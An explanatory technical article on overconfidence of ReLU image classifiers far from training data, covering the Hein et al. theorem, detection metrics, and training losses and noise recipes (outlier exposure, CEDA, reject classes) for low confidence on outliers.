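# Training ReLU classifiers for low confidence on noise and adversarially optimized inputs

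## Why do ReLU classifiers grow confident far from their training data?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples and usually classifies new examples from the same source well. But a network trained on handwritten digits has no output for "not a digit", so it also assigns ten probabilities to a photograph of a dog or a patch of static, and one of them can be close to 100%. Low-confidence training methods address this by also training the network on inputs from outside its task, pushing it towards equal probabilities for all classes on them. These inputs may be random noise, real images of other things, or noise that a search procedure has altered to maximize the network's confidence.

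Much of this work builds on a theorem that Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. According to the theorem, near-certainty far from the training data is almost unavoidable for networks that use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, t) applied between the layers of many neural networks. The cause is the kind of function such a network computes, regardless of its training examples.

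### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}$$

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the leading class's probability rises quickly with its gap over the others. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. Its lowest possible value is 1/K, when the prediction is uniform, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred.

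An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. This distinction alone doesn't determine how confident a good classifier should be. Hein and colleagues point out that a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero, so a digit classifier shouldn't be unsure about every letter.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using confidence itself as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments pointed two ways. A classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, which is absurd if one reads the number as a probability of being right. Yet real digits usually scored higher still, so the ranking carried information that the level did not. (Their network used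 a smooth relative of the ReLU, the GELU, so ReLUs have no monopoly on the problem.)

### Two measures of detection, and a trap

The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random outlier, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Below 50%, outliers tend to score as more familiar than in-distribution inputs. The noise in the MNIST experiment gave an AUROC of 90%.

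AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working detector has only one. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is therefore measured at a single threshold, the one at which the detector recognizes 95% of the positive group. FPR95 is the share of the other group that the detector wrongly labels positive at that threshold.

Papers differ in which group they treat as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, chose in-distribution inputs, as did Hein and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, chose outliers, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of outliers.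 Swapping the groups leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also flipped, but it can change FPR95 greatly. Suppose 90 of 100 outliers score below every in-distribution image and the other 10 score above every in-distribution image. AUROC is then 90%. With in-distribution images as positives, FPR95 is 10%, because the detector accepts only those 10 outliers. With outliers as positives, FPR95 is 100%, because flagging 95 outliers requires a threshold above every in-distribution image.

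Papers still differ on whether in-distribution data or outliers count as the positive class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution data as positive. The medical imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) treat outliers as positive for AUROC, but set the FPR95 threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution data. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures across papers therefore has to check each paper's definition.

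### A ReLU network is affine in pieces

An affine function is a linear map plus a constant, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. Each layer of a ReLU network applies an affine map and then sets the negative results to zero. For a given input, every hidden unit is therefore either on, passing its value through, or off, passing zero. Fix that on/off pattern and the ReLUs drop out of the picture: each amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0. What remains is a chain of affine maps, and such a chain collapses into a single one,

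$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector of K offsets. The entry of V for a class and an input feature is the rate at which that class's logit changes with that feature.

The formula holds for all inputs that share the same on/off pattern. Each hidden unit switches at a boundary that is flat within the region, so these inputs form an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. This intersection, called a linear region, is a convex polytope that may extend to infinity. A network with N hidden units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The same description covers convolutional and residual layers, skip connections, average and max pooling, and the leaky ReLU. The slope of such a network can change only at the boundaries between regions, so it stays constant once an input moves past the last boundary.

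### The theorem, step by step

For any input x other than the origin, the points αx move outwards along a ray from the origin as the factor α grows.

The ray eventually enters one region and stays there. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can cross between them only finitely many times.

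From there on a single affine map applies, and each logit is a straight line in α:

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the row of V for class k, and its inner product with x, $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, is the slope of the logit along the ray. Let k* be the class with the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of its logit gives

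$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every exponent is α times a negative number plus a constant offset. The offsets may favour another class at smaller α, but as α grows, the negative terms outweigh them. The sum therefore shrinks to zero, and the probability of class k* tends to 1.

The theorem does not specify a distance, but its proof allows a rough estimate. If the winning slope exceeds every other by at least δ and the offsets are small, ten-class confidence passes 99.9% by an α of about 9.1/δ, provided the ray has reached its final region. Halving δ doubles this distance.

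The result assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If two classes had the same row, the gap between their logits would stay constant however far the input moved within the region, and if that shared slope were also the largest, the two classes would split the probability in a fixed ratio. Hein and colleagues call this "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Identical rows in all the outer regions would make confidence level off instead of climbing, although they note that nobody knows how to enforce this through training.

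The other qualification is that the result holds only for "almost any" x. Even when the rows differ, two classes can tie along directions where $\langle v_k - v_m, x\rangle = 0$. For each pair of classes in each region, these directions form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the whole space. Finitely many hyperplanes have no volume, so a direction drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoids them all with probability 1. The theorem still holds for a direction close to a hyperplane, but δ is small there and confidence rises slowly.

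The training data matter to the argument only in that any finite dataset fits inside some ball, which the ray eventually leaves. A network trained to be unsure on a million noise images is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it too. Training can change the distance at which confidence becomes high, as Hein and colleagues checked by scaling up noise, but it cannot remove the limit unless it produces those identical rows.

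### An example on a line

Let the input be a single number x, with class A clustered around x = 1 and class B around x = 3. A small network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-3)$, and the logits

$$f_A = 4 - h_1 + 0.5\,h_2, \qquad f_B = h_1 - h_2.$$

The units switch on at 0 and at 3, which cuts the line into three regions. With two classes, confidence equals $1/(1+e^{-|g|})$, where g is the gap between the logits. The last column gives the confidence after dividing both logits by 10.

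| Input x | Logit A | Logit B | Confidence | Confidence, logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4 | 0 | 98.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 (class A data) | 3 | 1 | 88.1% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 (class B data) | 1 | 3 | 88.1% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| 11 | −3 | 3 | 99.8% | 64.6% |
| 23 | −9 | 3 | 99.9994% | 76.9% |
| 239 | −117 | 3 | over 99.9999% | 99.9994% |

To the right of x = 3, the logit for B stays at 3 while the logit for A falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in x. As the gap widens, the softmax gives B a probability closer to 1. This happens because the network extends the last of its three affine pieces, which begins at x = 3 among the class B data, and not because there is more evidence for B. At x = 23, twenty units from the nearest training example, the network is far more confident than it is on the training data.

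To the left of 0, both hidden units are off, so both slopes are zero. This is the theorem's exception for identical rows. Confidence levels off there at 98.2%, so the exception does not guarantee low confidence.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax, as in the last column of the table. It takes little compute, needs no retraining, and with T above 1 lowers every confidence that is not already at the minimum. It can be useful for ordinary image outliers. Liang and colleagues combined a temperature of 1000 with a small adjustment to each input. In one test, with a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and cropped images from another photo collection as outliers, this cut the share of outliers accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

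Along a ray, however, temperature scaling divides every slope by T, so the largest slope stays the largest. Confidence still tends to 1, but it reaches a given level roughly T times further out. In the table, the network with T = 10 is as confident at x = 239 as the plain network is at x = 23, while its confidence on real data has dropped to 55%. With two classes, every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs does not change and a detector built on it is no better than before. With more classes the ranking can change, but temperature scaling did not fix the overconfidence of the networks that Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) tested in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. On noise images multiplied by 2000, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 98.7% without temperature scaling and 98.4% with it.

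Rejecting inputs whose confidence falls below some threshold doesn't catch inputs far from the training data, because those have the highest confidence. An extra output class for outliers doesn't reliably catch them either if its logit is computed like the others. It adds a row to V, and far from the data the network predicts that class only along rays where its slope is the largest.

### Inputs without limits, and images in a cube

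The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, as laboratory values, sensor readings and elapsed time can, at least approximately. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that the same limit holds when a single feature is scaled up and the others stay fixed, provided that V has no zero entries in the final region and no two classes respond equally to that feature. A decision boundary parallel to the feature's axis breaks these conditions. On the paper's two-dimensional test problem, only about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in a region with a zero entry. The paper also shows that the uncertainty scores of ensembles, which average several networks, settle at a fixed value far from the training data, though not necessarily a confident one.

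Time is a natural example of a single growing feature. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to classifiers that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a date. The theorem describes the limit as the date goes to infinity, but the models in that study reached their limiting predictions only a few years beyond the time points they had been given, well within the range a doctor might ask about.

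Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, observe that layer normalization, which rescales the activations of each input separately, keeps the logits bounded and so prevents confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. Batch normalization does not bound the logits, because it relies on statistics from the training set. Ziomek and Whittle (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a matching bound for infinitely wide networks. Confidence can still be high, however, because bounded logits can lie far apart. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that results for ReLU networks do not automatically extend to smooth activations. The GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens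 out on one side.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image with d pixel values is a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. Multiplying it by a large enough α moves it outside the cube, where it is no longer an image. Hein and colleagues therefore say that their theorem does not directly apply to images, but their experiments still found overconfidence inside the cube. On smoothed random noise, their normally trained networks had a mean confidence of 46% for MNIST, 72% for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 82.5% for CIFAR-10 and 61% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A uniform prediction would have been 10% for the first three and 1% for the last. Earlier, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had used evolutionary search and gradient methods to produce unrecognizable images that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence.

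However, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found on eight datasets that classifiers' predictions tended to drift towards the overall class frequencies, a cautious answer, as inputs became less like the training data. Unfamiliar inputs matched the learned weights poorly, so their signal faded from layer to layer and the network's constant terms dominated the output. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns only the magnitude of inputs, because blurred photographs and sketches are unusual in structure but ordinary in magnitude. For images, then, high confidence on outliers is a tendency with many exceptions, and experiments have to establish how strong it is. Kang and colleagues also found that their pattern did not hold for inputs optimized against the network, where the signal grew from layer to layer.

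### Searching for the worst input nearby

Adversarial perturbation produces these optimized inputs by changing an input slightly, in whatever way most affects the network's output. The changed input must stay within the epsilon-ball around the original, which is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it under some chosen measure. Hein and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, so with ε = 0.3 each value may move by up to 30% of the full range.

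The standard search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of some objective with respect to the input, takes a small step that improves the objective, moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. The classic attack changes a real image to get a wrong label. The search for adversarial noise instead starts from a noise image and raises the largest class probability, whichever class that is. Hein and colleagues ran 200 steps of size 0.0075, enough to cross from the centre of the ball to its edge five times. The altered images still looked like noise, but on all four datasets the normally trained networks' mean confidence on them rose to 100.0% after rounding. AUROC fell to 3.5% or less, so nearly every adversarial noise image received higher confidence than nearly every real one.

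PGD can prove that a network is confident on some input by finding one, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists, because it may have started in a bad place or stopped too early. Ruling out confident inputs throughout a ball requires a certified bound, which is a proven upper limit on the network's confidence at every point in the ball.

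## Which losses teach a classifier to be unsure?

Low-confidence training keeps the usual training loss and adds one term to it. The usual loss is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the labelled examples. The added term penalizes confidence on training outliers, the inputs from outside the task on which the network should be unsure. The whole objective is

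$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(z)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the source of the labelled data, $p_{\text{out}}$ the source of the outliers, $L_{\text{out}}$ the penalty and λ its weight.

Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 by filling half of each training batch with noise images, a method they call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Hendrycks and colleagues instead take outliers from a large dataset of real images or text, a method called outlier exposure. They used λ = 0.5 for images and λ = 1 for text, after looking for values that barely changed classification accuracy.

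### Three names for one penalty

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution U and the network's prediction. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Here it works out as

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(z)) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k(z)} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z) \;-\; \log K.$$

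The first term on the right is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is the penalty in outlier exposure. The second is a constant, 2.30 for ten classes, so dropping it changes neither the gradients nor the best solution. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) proposed the entropic open-set loss, which has the same outlier term.

Giving every outlier a random label would produce the same penalty on average. Meinke and Hein (2019) point out in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* that averaging over all K labels gives the same expected loss with less random variation.

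The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. Swapping them gives log K minus the entropy of the prediction, so minimizing the swapped version maximizes entropy. Dhamija and colleagues describe their loss as maximizing entropy, and both versions do reach their minimum at the uniform prediction. But the swapped version has a much smaller gradient on very confident outliers.

The target can also be non-uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target when some classes are much more common than others, though the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) uses a target that moves from the true label towards uniform as the perturbation to a training image grows.

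Hein and colleagues defined a different penalty, the logarithm of the confidence itself:

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = \max_{k}\,\log p_k(z).$$

The penalty in the 2018 paper is also lowest at the uniform prediction, but it involves only the class with the highest predicted probability. Meinke and Hein later described the method as averaging over all classes, which would make the penalty cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between these two penalties, which treat very confident outliers quite differently.

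### Correcting very confident outliers

Training changes the network's weights by way of the logits, so the derivative with respect to each logit shows how hard a penalty pushes. Since $\log p_k = f_k - \log\sum_l e^{f_l}$, the derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to the logit $f_j$ is $1 - p_j$ if j = k, and $-p_j$ otherwise. For cross-entropy to uniform, averaging over k and flipping the sign gives

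$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial f_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{K}.$$

For maximal log confidence, with m as the leading class, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial f_m} = 1 - p_m, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial f_j} = -p_j \;\text{ for } j \neq m.$$

Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. Both penalties therefore lower the top logit, but by very different amounts. With ten classes, the derivatives on the top logit are:

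| Confidence on the outlier | Cross-entropy to uniform | Maximal log confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 55% | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 90% | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 99.9% | 0.899 | 0.001 |

For a ten-class classifier that is 99.9% confident on an outlier, cross-entropy to uniform pushes the top logit down 899 times as hard as a penalty on maximal log confidence does. Maximal log confidence cannot rise above zero, so its penalty levels off as confidence nears 100%. Lowering the outlier's confidence from 99.9% to 99% reduces that penalty by only 0.009. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, the same change reduces cross-entropy to uniform by 2.07, because cross-entropy also depends on the logarithms of those nine small probabilities.

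When the penalty is maximal log confidence, the outliers that most need correcting contribute almost nothing to a training step. This need not ruin a network trained from scratch, because its predictions usually start out fairly even and the penalty can act before the network becomes very confident on outliers. Hein and colleagues trained from scratch. The problem is more serious for a finished classifier that is already very confident on many outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned finished classifiers, and cross-entropy to the uniform distribution suits that case much better.

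Near the uniform prediction, maximal log confidence has the larger gradient instead. The gradient of cross-entropy to uniform shrinks smoothly to zero, while maximal log confidence still has a derivative of almost 0.9 with respect to the logit of whichever class is slightly ahead. At exact uniformity, where all classes tie, maximal log confidence has a kink and no unique gradient, so with finite training steps the leading class can keep changing.

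### Shrinking the features as well

Dhamija and colleagues also proposed a loss that acts one layer earlier, on the feature vector F(x), the activations that the last layer uses to compute the logits. If that layer has no constant terms, each logit is the inner product of F(x) with the weights for its class, so a zero feature vector makes every logit zero and the prediction uniform.

The entropic open-set loss does not require this, since a long feature vector can also give equal logits if it happens to have the same inner product with every class's weights. A small change to that vector can upset the balance. The objectosphere loss removes this possibility by adding a second term to the entropic open-set loss:

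$$\mu \times \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for a labelled example,}\\ \lVert F(z)\rVert^2 & \text{for an outlier.}\end{cases}$$

This term pushes the features of labelled examples out to a length of at least ξ and those of outliers towards zero. Dhamija and colleagues prove that for an outlier, the combined loss has its only minimum at the zero vector. (Their μ plays no part in balancing outliers against labelled data. It balances the feature term against the entropic loss.)

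In a small network trained to classify MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as training outliers, ordinary training produced feature vectors with an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar test characters. These averages fell to 50 and 1.5 with the entropic open-set loss, and to 77 and 2.2 with the objectosphere loss. The entropic loss alone thus shrank the outliers' features, and the extra term in the objectosphere loss mostly kept the digits' features long. That term also adds two settings to tune, μ and ξ. With some random starting weights, the entropic loss worked just as well or better in the digit network.

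### What would an ideal network predict?

Even a perfect optimizer would not give every training outlier a uniform prediction, because outliers and labelled data can occupy the same part of the input space. Suppose the network could produce any prediction at any input and had unlimited data. With cross-entropy to uniform as the penalty, a single input x contributes

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log p_k(x), \qquad w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

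to the objective. Here $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are the densities of the two sources at x, and $p(k\mid x)$ is the true probability of label k for an in-distribution input that looks like x. Under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, the minimum requires $w_k/p_k$ to be the same for every class, so each probability is proportional to its weight. The ideal prediction for class y is therefore

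$$p^*_y(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y\mid x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves this result. Meinke and Hein had already derived the same formula by starting from a population that mixes in-distribution inputs with outliers whose labels are uniform. In their model, λ is the expected number of outliers per in-distribution input, so it is more than a tuning parameter.

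For a digit classifier with ten classes and an input whose label would be certain if it were in-distribution, the ideal confidence is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 when the weighted densities $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are equal. It falls to (1 + 0.9)/10 = 0.19 when $\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is nine times $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. If the two are equal but the in-distribution label is equally likely to be either of two digits, the ideal confidence is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.30. A confidence of 0.55 can therefore mean a clear digit that might be an outlier, or an ambiguous digit in a region without outliers.

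Raising λ lowers the ideal confidence wherever the two sources overlap, but its effect in practice depends on the task. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained outlier exposure networks with different values of λ and measured FPR95, with in-distribution images as positives. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the average FPR95 from 52% to 35%, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. On CIFAR-10, the same change made little difference, with averages of 14% and 15%.

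The formula does not hold for maximal log confidence. For an input with a certain label y, let a be $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and b be $\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$. As long as y is the leading class, the input contributes $(b-a)\log p_y$ to the objective. (Letting another class lead makes both parts of the loss worse.) This is minimized by full confidence when a > b and by the uniform prediction when b > a. The ideal network therefore jumps between the two where a = b, and its confidence is no longer a graded estimate of how likely the input is to be an outlier. With outliers nine times denser, its confidence is 0.10, where the formula gives 0.19. With in-distribution data nine times denser, it is 1 instead of 0.91.

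Where both densities are zero, the ideal prediction is undefined. The loss does not penalize any prediction there, so the network's architecture and the course of its training determine what it predicts. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space, such as uniform noise over the image cube. The ideal prediction is then defined everywhere, but a finite sample of noise will practically never include anything like a photograph. A network they trained to tell CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise separated the two perfectly, but its AUROC on seven other kinds of outlier averaged 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

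### A class of their own for outliers

The main alternative is to add a reject class, also called a background class, as output K + 1 and train the network to predict it for every outlier. Training needs no special penalty, since each outlier is an example with the label K + 1. Object detectors commonly use such a class for image regions that contain no object. Dhamija and colleagues see the reject class as an extension of a 1990 handwriting recognizer that added a constant to the softmax denominator to represent "none of the above".

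With the same weights as before, the ideal network gives the reject class a probability of

$$\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

and divides the rest among the ordinary classes in proportion to $p(y\mid x)$. For a certain label and equal weighted densities, this means 50% for the label and 50% for the reject class. A network trained towards uniform predictions has nowhere to put that second half, so it spreads it over all ten classes, and the label ends up with 55%.

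Dhamija and colleagues object that a reject class forces the network to map all outliers to one region of its feature space, even if they differ greatly from one another or some closely resemble a known class. They also doubt that a limited set of training outliers can represent all possible outliers. Their digit experiment supports these objections. They set each network's threshold so that 0.1% of unfamiliar Devanagari characters were accepted as digits, then measured the share of real digits that the network both accepted and classified correctly. That share was 44% with the reject class, 87% with the entropic open-set loss and 91% with the objectosphere loss.

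Their CIFAR-10 results were less clear. With SVHN house numbers as test outliers and the same 0.1% limit, ordinary training reached 29%, the reject class 30%, the entropic open-set loss 23% and the objectosphere loss 34%. The entropic loss therefore did worse than training without outliers. Multiplying the objectosphere network's confidence by the length of the feature vector raised its result to 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues also found reject classes less competitive than training for low confidence, even with outlier exposure.

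### Do these methods measure the same thing?

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that the two designs estimate the same two quantities. One is $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, the probability that x is in-distribution, which equals $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ divided by $p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The other is $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label if it is. The algebra bears this out for cross-entropy to uniform, because the ideal confidence from the previous formula can be rewritten as

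$$\max_y p^*_y(x) = \frac{1}{K} + p(\text{in}\mid x)\left[\max_y p(y\mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\right].$$

A classifier with a reject class provides $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ and $\max_y p(y\mid x)$ separately, so its user can choose how to combine them. One minus the reject probability is $p(\text{in}\mid x)$. The largest probability among the K ordinary classes is $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ times $\max_y p(y\mid x)$. Adding 1/K of the reject probability to this product gives exactly the ideal confidence of outlier exposure.

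The choice of score can change which input looks more familiar. Suppose one image is 90% likely to be in-distribution and its best label has a 50% chance, while another is 50% likely to be in-distribution and its best label has a 100% chance. The first image scores higher on $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, 0.90 against 0.50, but lower on outlier exposure's confidence, 0.46 against 0.55.

These equivalences hold for ideal networks, and real ones might approach the ideal at very different speeds. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the methods with the same architecture, schedule and training outliers, which came from the large photograph collection OpenImages. They also built a network with K ordinary outputs and a separate output for $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, and combined them with the formula above. The table gives FPR95 averaged over several kinds of test outlier. Lower values are better.

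| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| Reject class, scored by one minus the reject probability | 19.2% | 31.1% |
| Reject class, scored by the largest ordinary class probability | 16.0% | 35.5% |
| Two sets of outputs on one network, combined | 16.4% | 33.2% |
| Two separate networks, combined | 21.4% | 41.9% |

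The figures for ordinary training and for two separate networks come from single runs, and the others are averages over five. Outlier exposure performs close to the combined outputs, as the theory predicts, and neither it nor the reject class comes out ahead on both datasets. This comparison is more careful than the 2018 ones, so the early conclusion against reject classes no longer looks reliable. But the last two rows show that the formula does not explain everything. Two separate networks estimate the same two quantities but do clearly worse, because they miss the improvement that each task gets from sharing features with the other.

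The best score for detecting outliers with a reject class also depends on the outliers. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one minus the reject probability let through only 4% of SVHN images, while the largest ordinary class probability let through 8%. On CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, the first score let through 73% and the second 55%. The separate estimate of $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ works well on outliers that are easy to tell apart from the training images, and the classifier's uncertainty about the label helps with the rest.

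Bitterwolf and colleagues also describe a task constructed so that outlier exposure fails. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin shows a national design and the other is the same in every country, so the best possible prediction for a photograph of the common side is uniform. If the training outliers are poker chips, their target is uniform too. A perfectly trained network then gives the same prediction for the common side of a coin as for a poker chip, and no confidence threshold can separate them. A network with a reject class can separate them because it can give the reject class a low probability for the coin while still spreading the rest evenly across countries. For unknown situations, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend either a reject class or a separate in-distribution output, scored by $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ times the largest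 label probability.

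## Which kinds of noise work as training outliers?

Random noise is the easiest training outlier to produce, since it takes a few lines of code and needs no second dataset. It also almost never contains an accidental example of a class the network should recognize. Hein and colleagues also preferred it because it assumes little about which outliers the classifier will receive later. But there are many ways to generate a random image, and a classifier trained for low confidence on one kind of noise can stay confident on everything else.

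### Why uniform noise is a narrow sample

The obvious way to generate noise is to draw each pixel value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice the samples are all alike, so they cover the unit cube poorly even though every image in it is equally likely.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values. The squared difference between two values drawn uniformly from [0, 1] averages 1/6, so two uniform noise images typically lie about $\sqrt{3072/6} \approx 22.6$ apart. Nearly all pairs are between 21.9 and 23.4 apart, although opposite corners of the cube of possible images are 55.4 apart. The average brightness of a noise image is almost always between 0.48 and 0.52, so uniform sampling practically never produces an image as dark as a night scene.

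Smooth images are even rarer. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while in uniform noise they differ by a third of the full range on average. Two neighbours in the noise have a 19% chance of differing by less than 0.1, and the chance that all 1,536 separate pairs in the image are this close is below $10^{-1100}$. A classifier can therefore distinguish uniform noise from photographs by its graininess alone. This helps explain why the network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on uniform noise was no better than guessing on other outliers.

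### The CEDA recipe

CEDA fills half of each training batch with noise that looks a little more like an image. Hein and colleagues made this noise as follows:

1. For half of the noise images, draw every pixel value uniformly at random. For the other half, take a training image and shuffle its pixels.
2. Blur each image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels.
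3. Stretch the contrast so that the values again span the full range from 0 to 1.

Shuffling a real image's pixels destroys their arrangement but keeps their values. A shuffled MNIST digit, for example, is still mostly black, so the classifier cannot identify all noise by its medium brightness. The later steps change the pixel values, so the finished noise keeps only part of this resemblance to real images.

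The filter gives the noise more low-frequency structure, meaning patterns that change slowly across the image. Neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated before filtering, but afterwards their correlation is roughly 0.78 at the weakest setting and 0.96 at the strongest, so the image shows soft blotches instead of grain.

Blurring also averages away most of the contrast. For uniform noise, the standard deviation of the pixel values falls from 0.29 to about 0.08 with the weakest blur and 0.03 with the strongest. Without the last step, the classifier would receive nearly flat grey images and could recognize them by their low contrast.

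The result is still a special kind of image, with blotches of various sizes but none of the sharp edges, straight lines or repeated textures common in real photographs.

### Where CEDA lowered confidence

For each dataset, Hein and colleagues trained one network normally and one with CEDA. Both used the same architecture and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that itself reduces overconfidence. They measured mean confidence and AUROC on noise generated the same way as in training and on real images from other datasets. A uniform prediction has a confidence of 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100.

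| Trained on | Test outliers | Confidence, normal | Confidence, CEDA | AUROC, normal | AUROC, CEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 49.2% | 10.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 65.4% | 37.3% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 82.1% | 78.7% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | Noise | 72.0% | 10.0% | 94.3% | 100.0% |
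| SVHN | Classroom photographs | 72.2% | 36.4% | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 55.1% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 100.0% |
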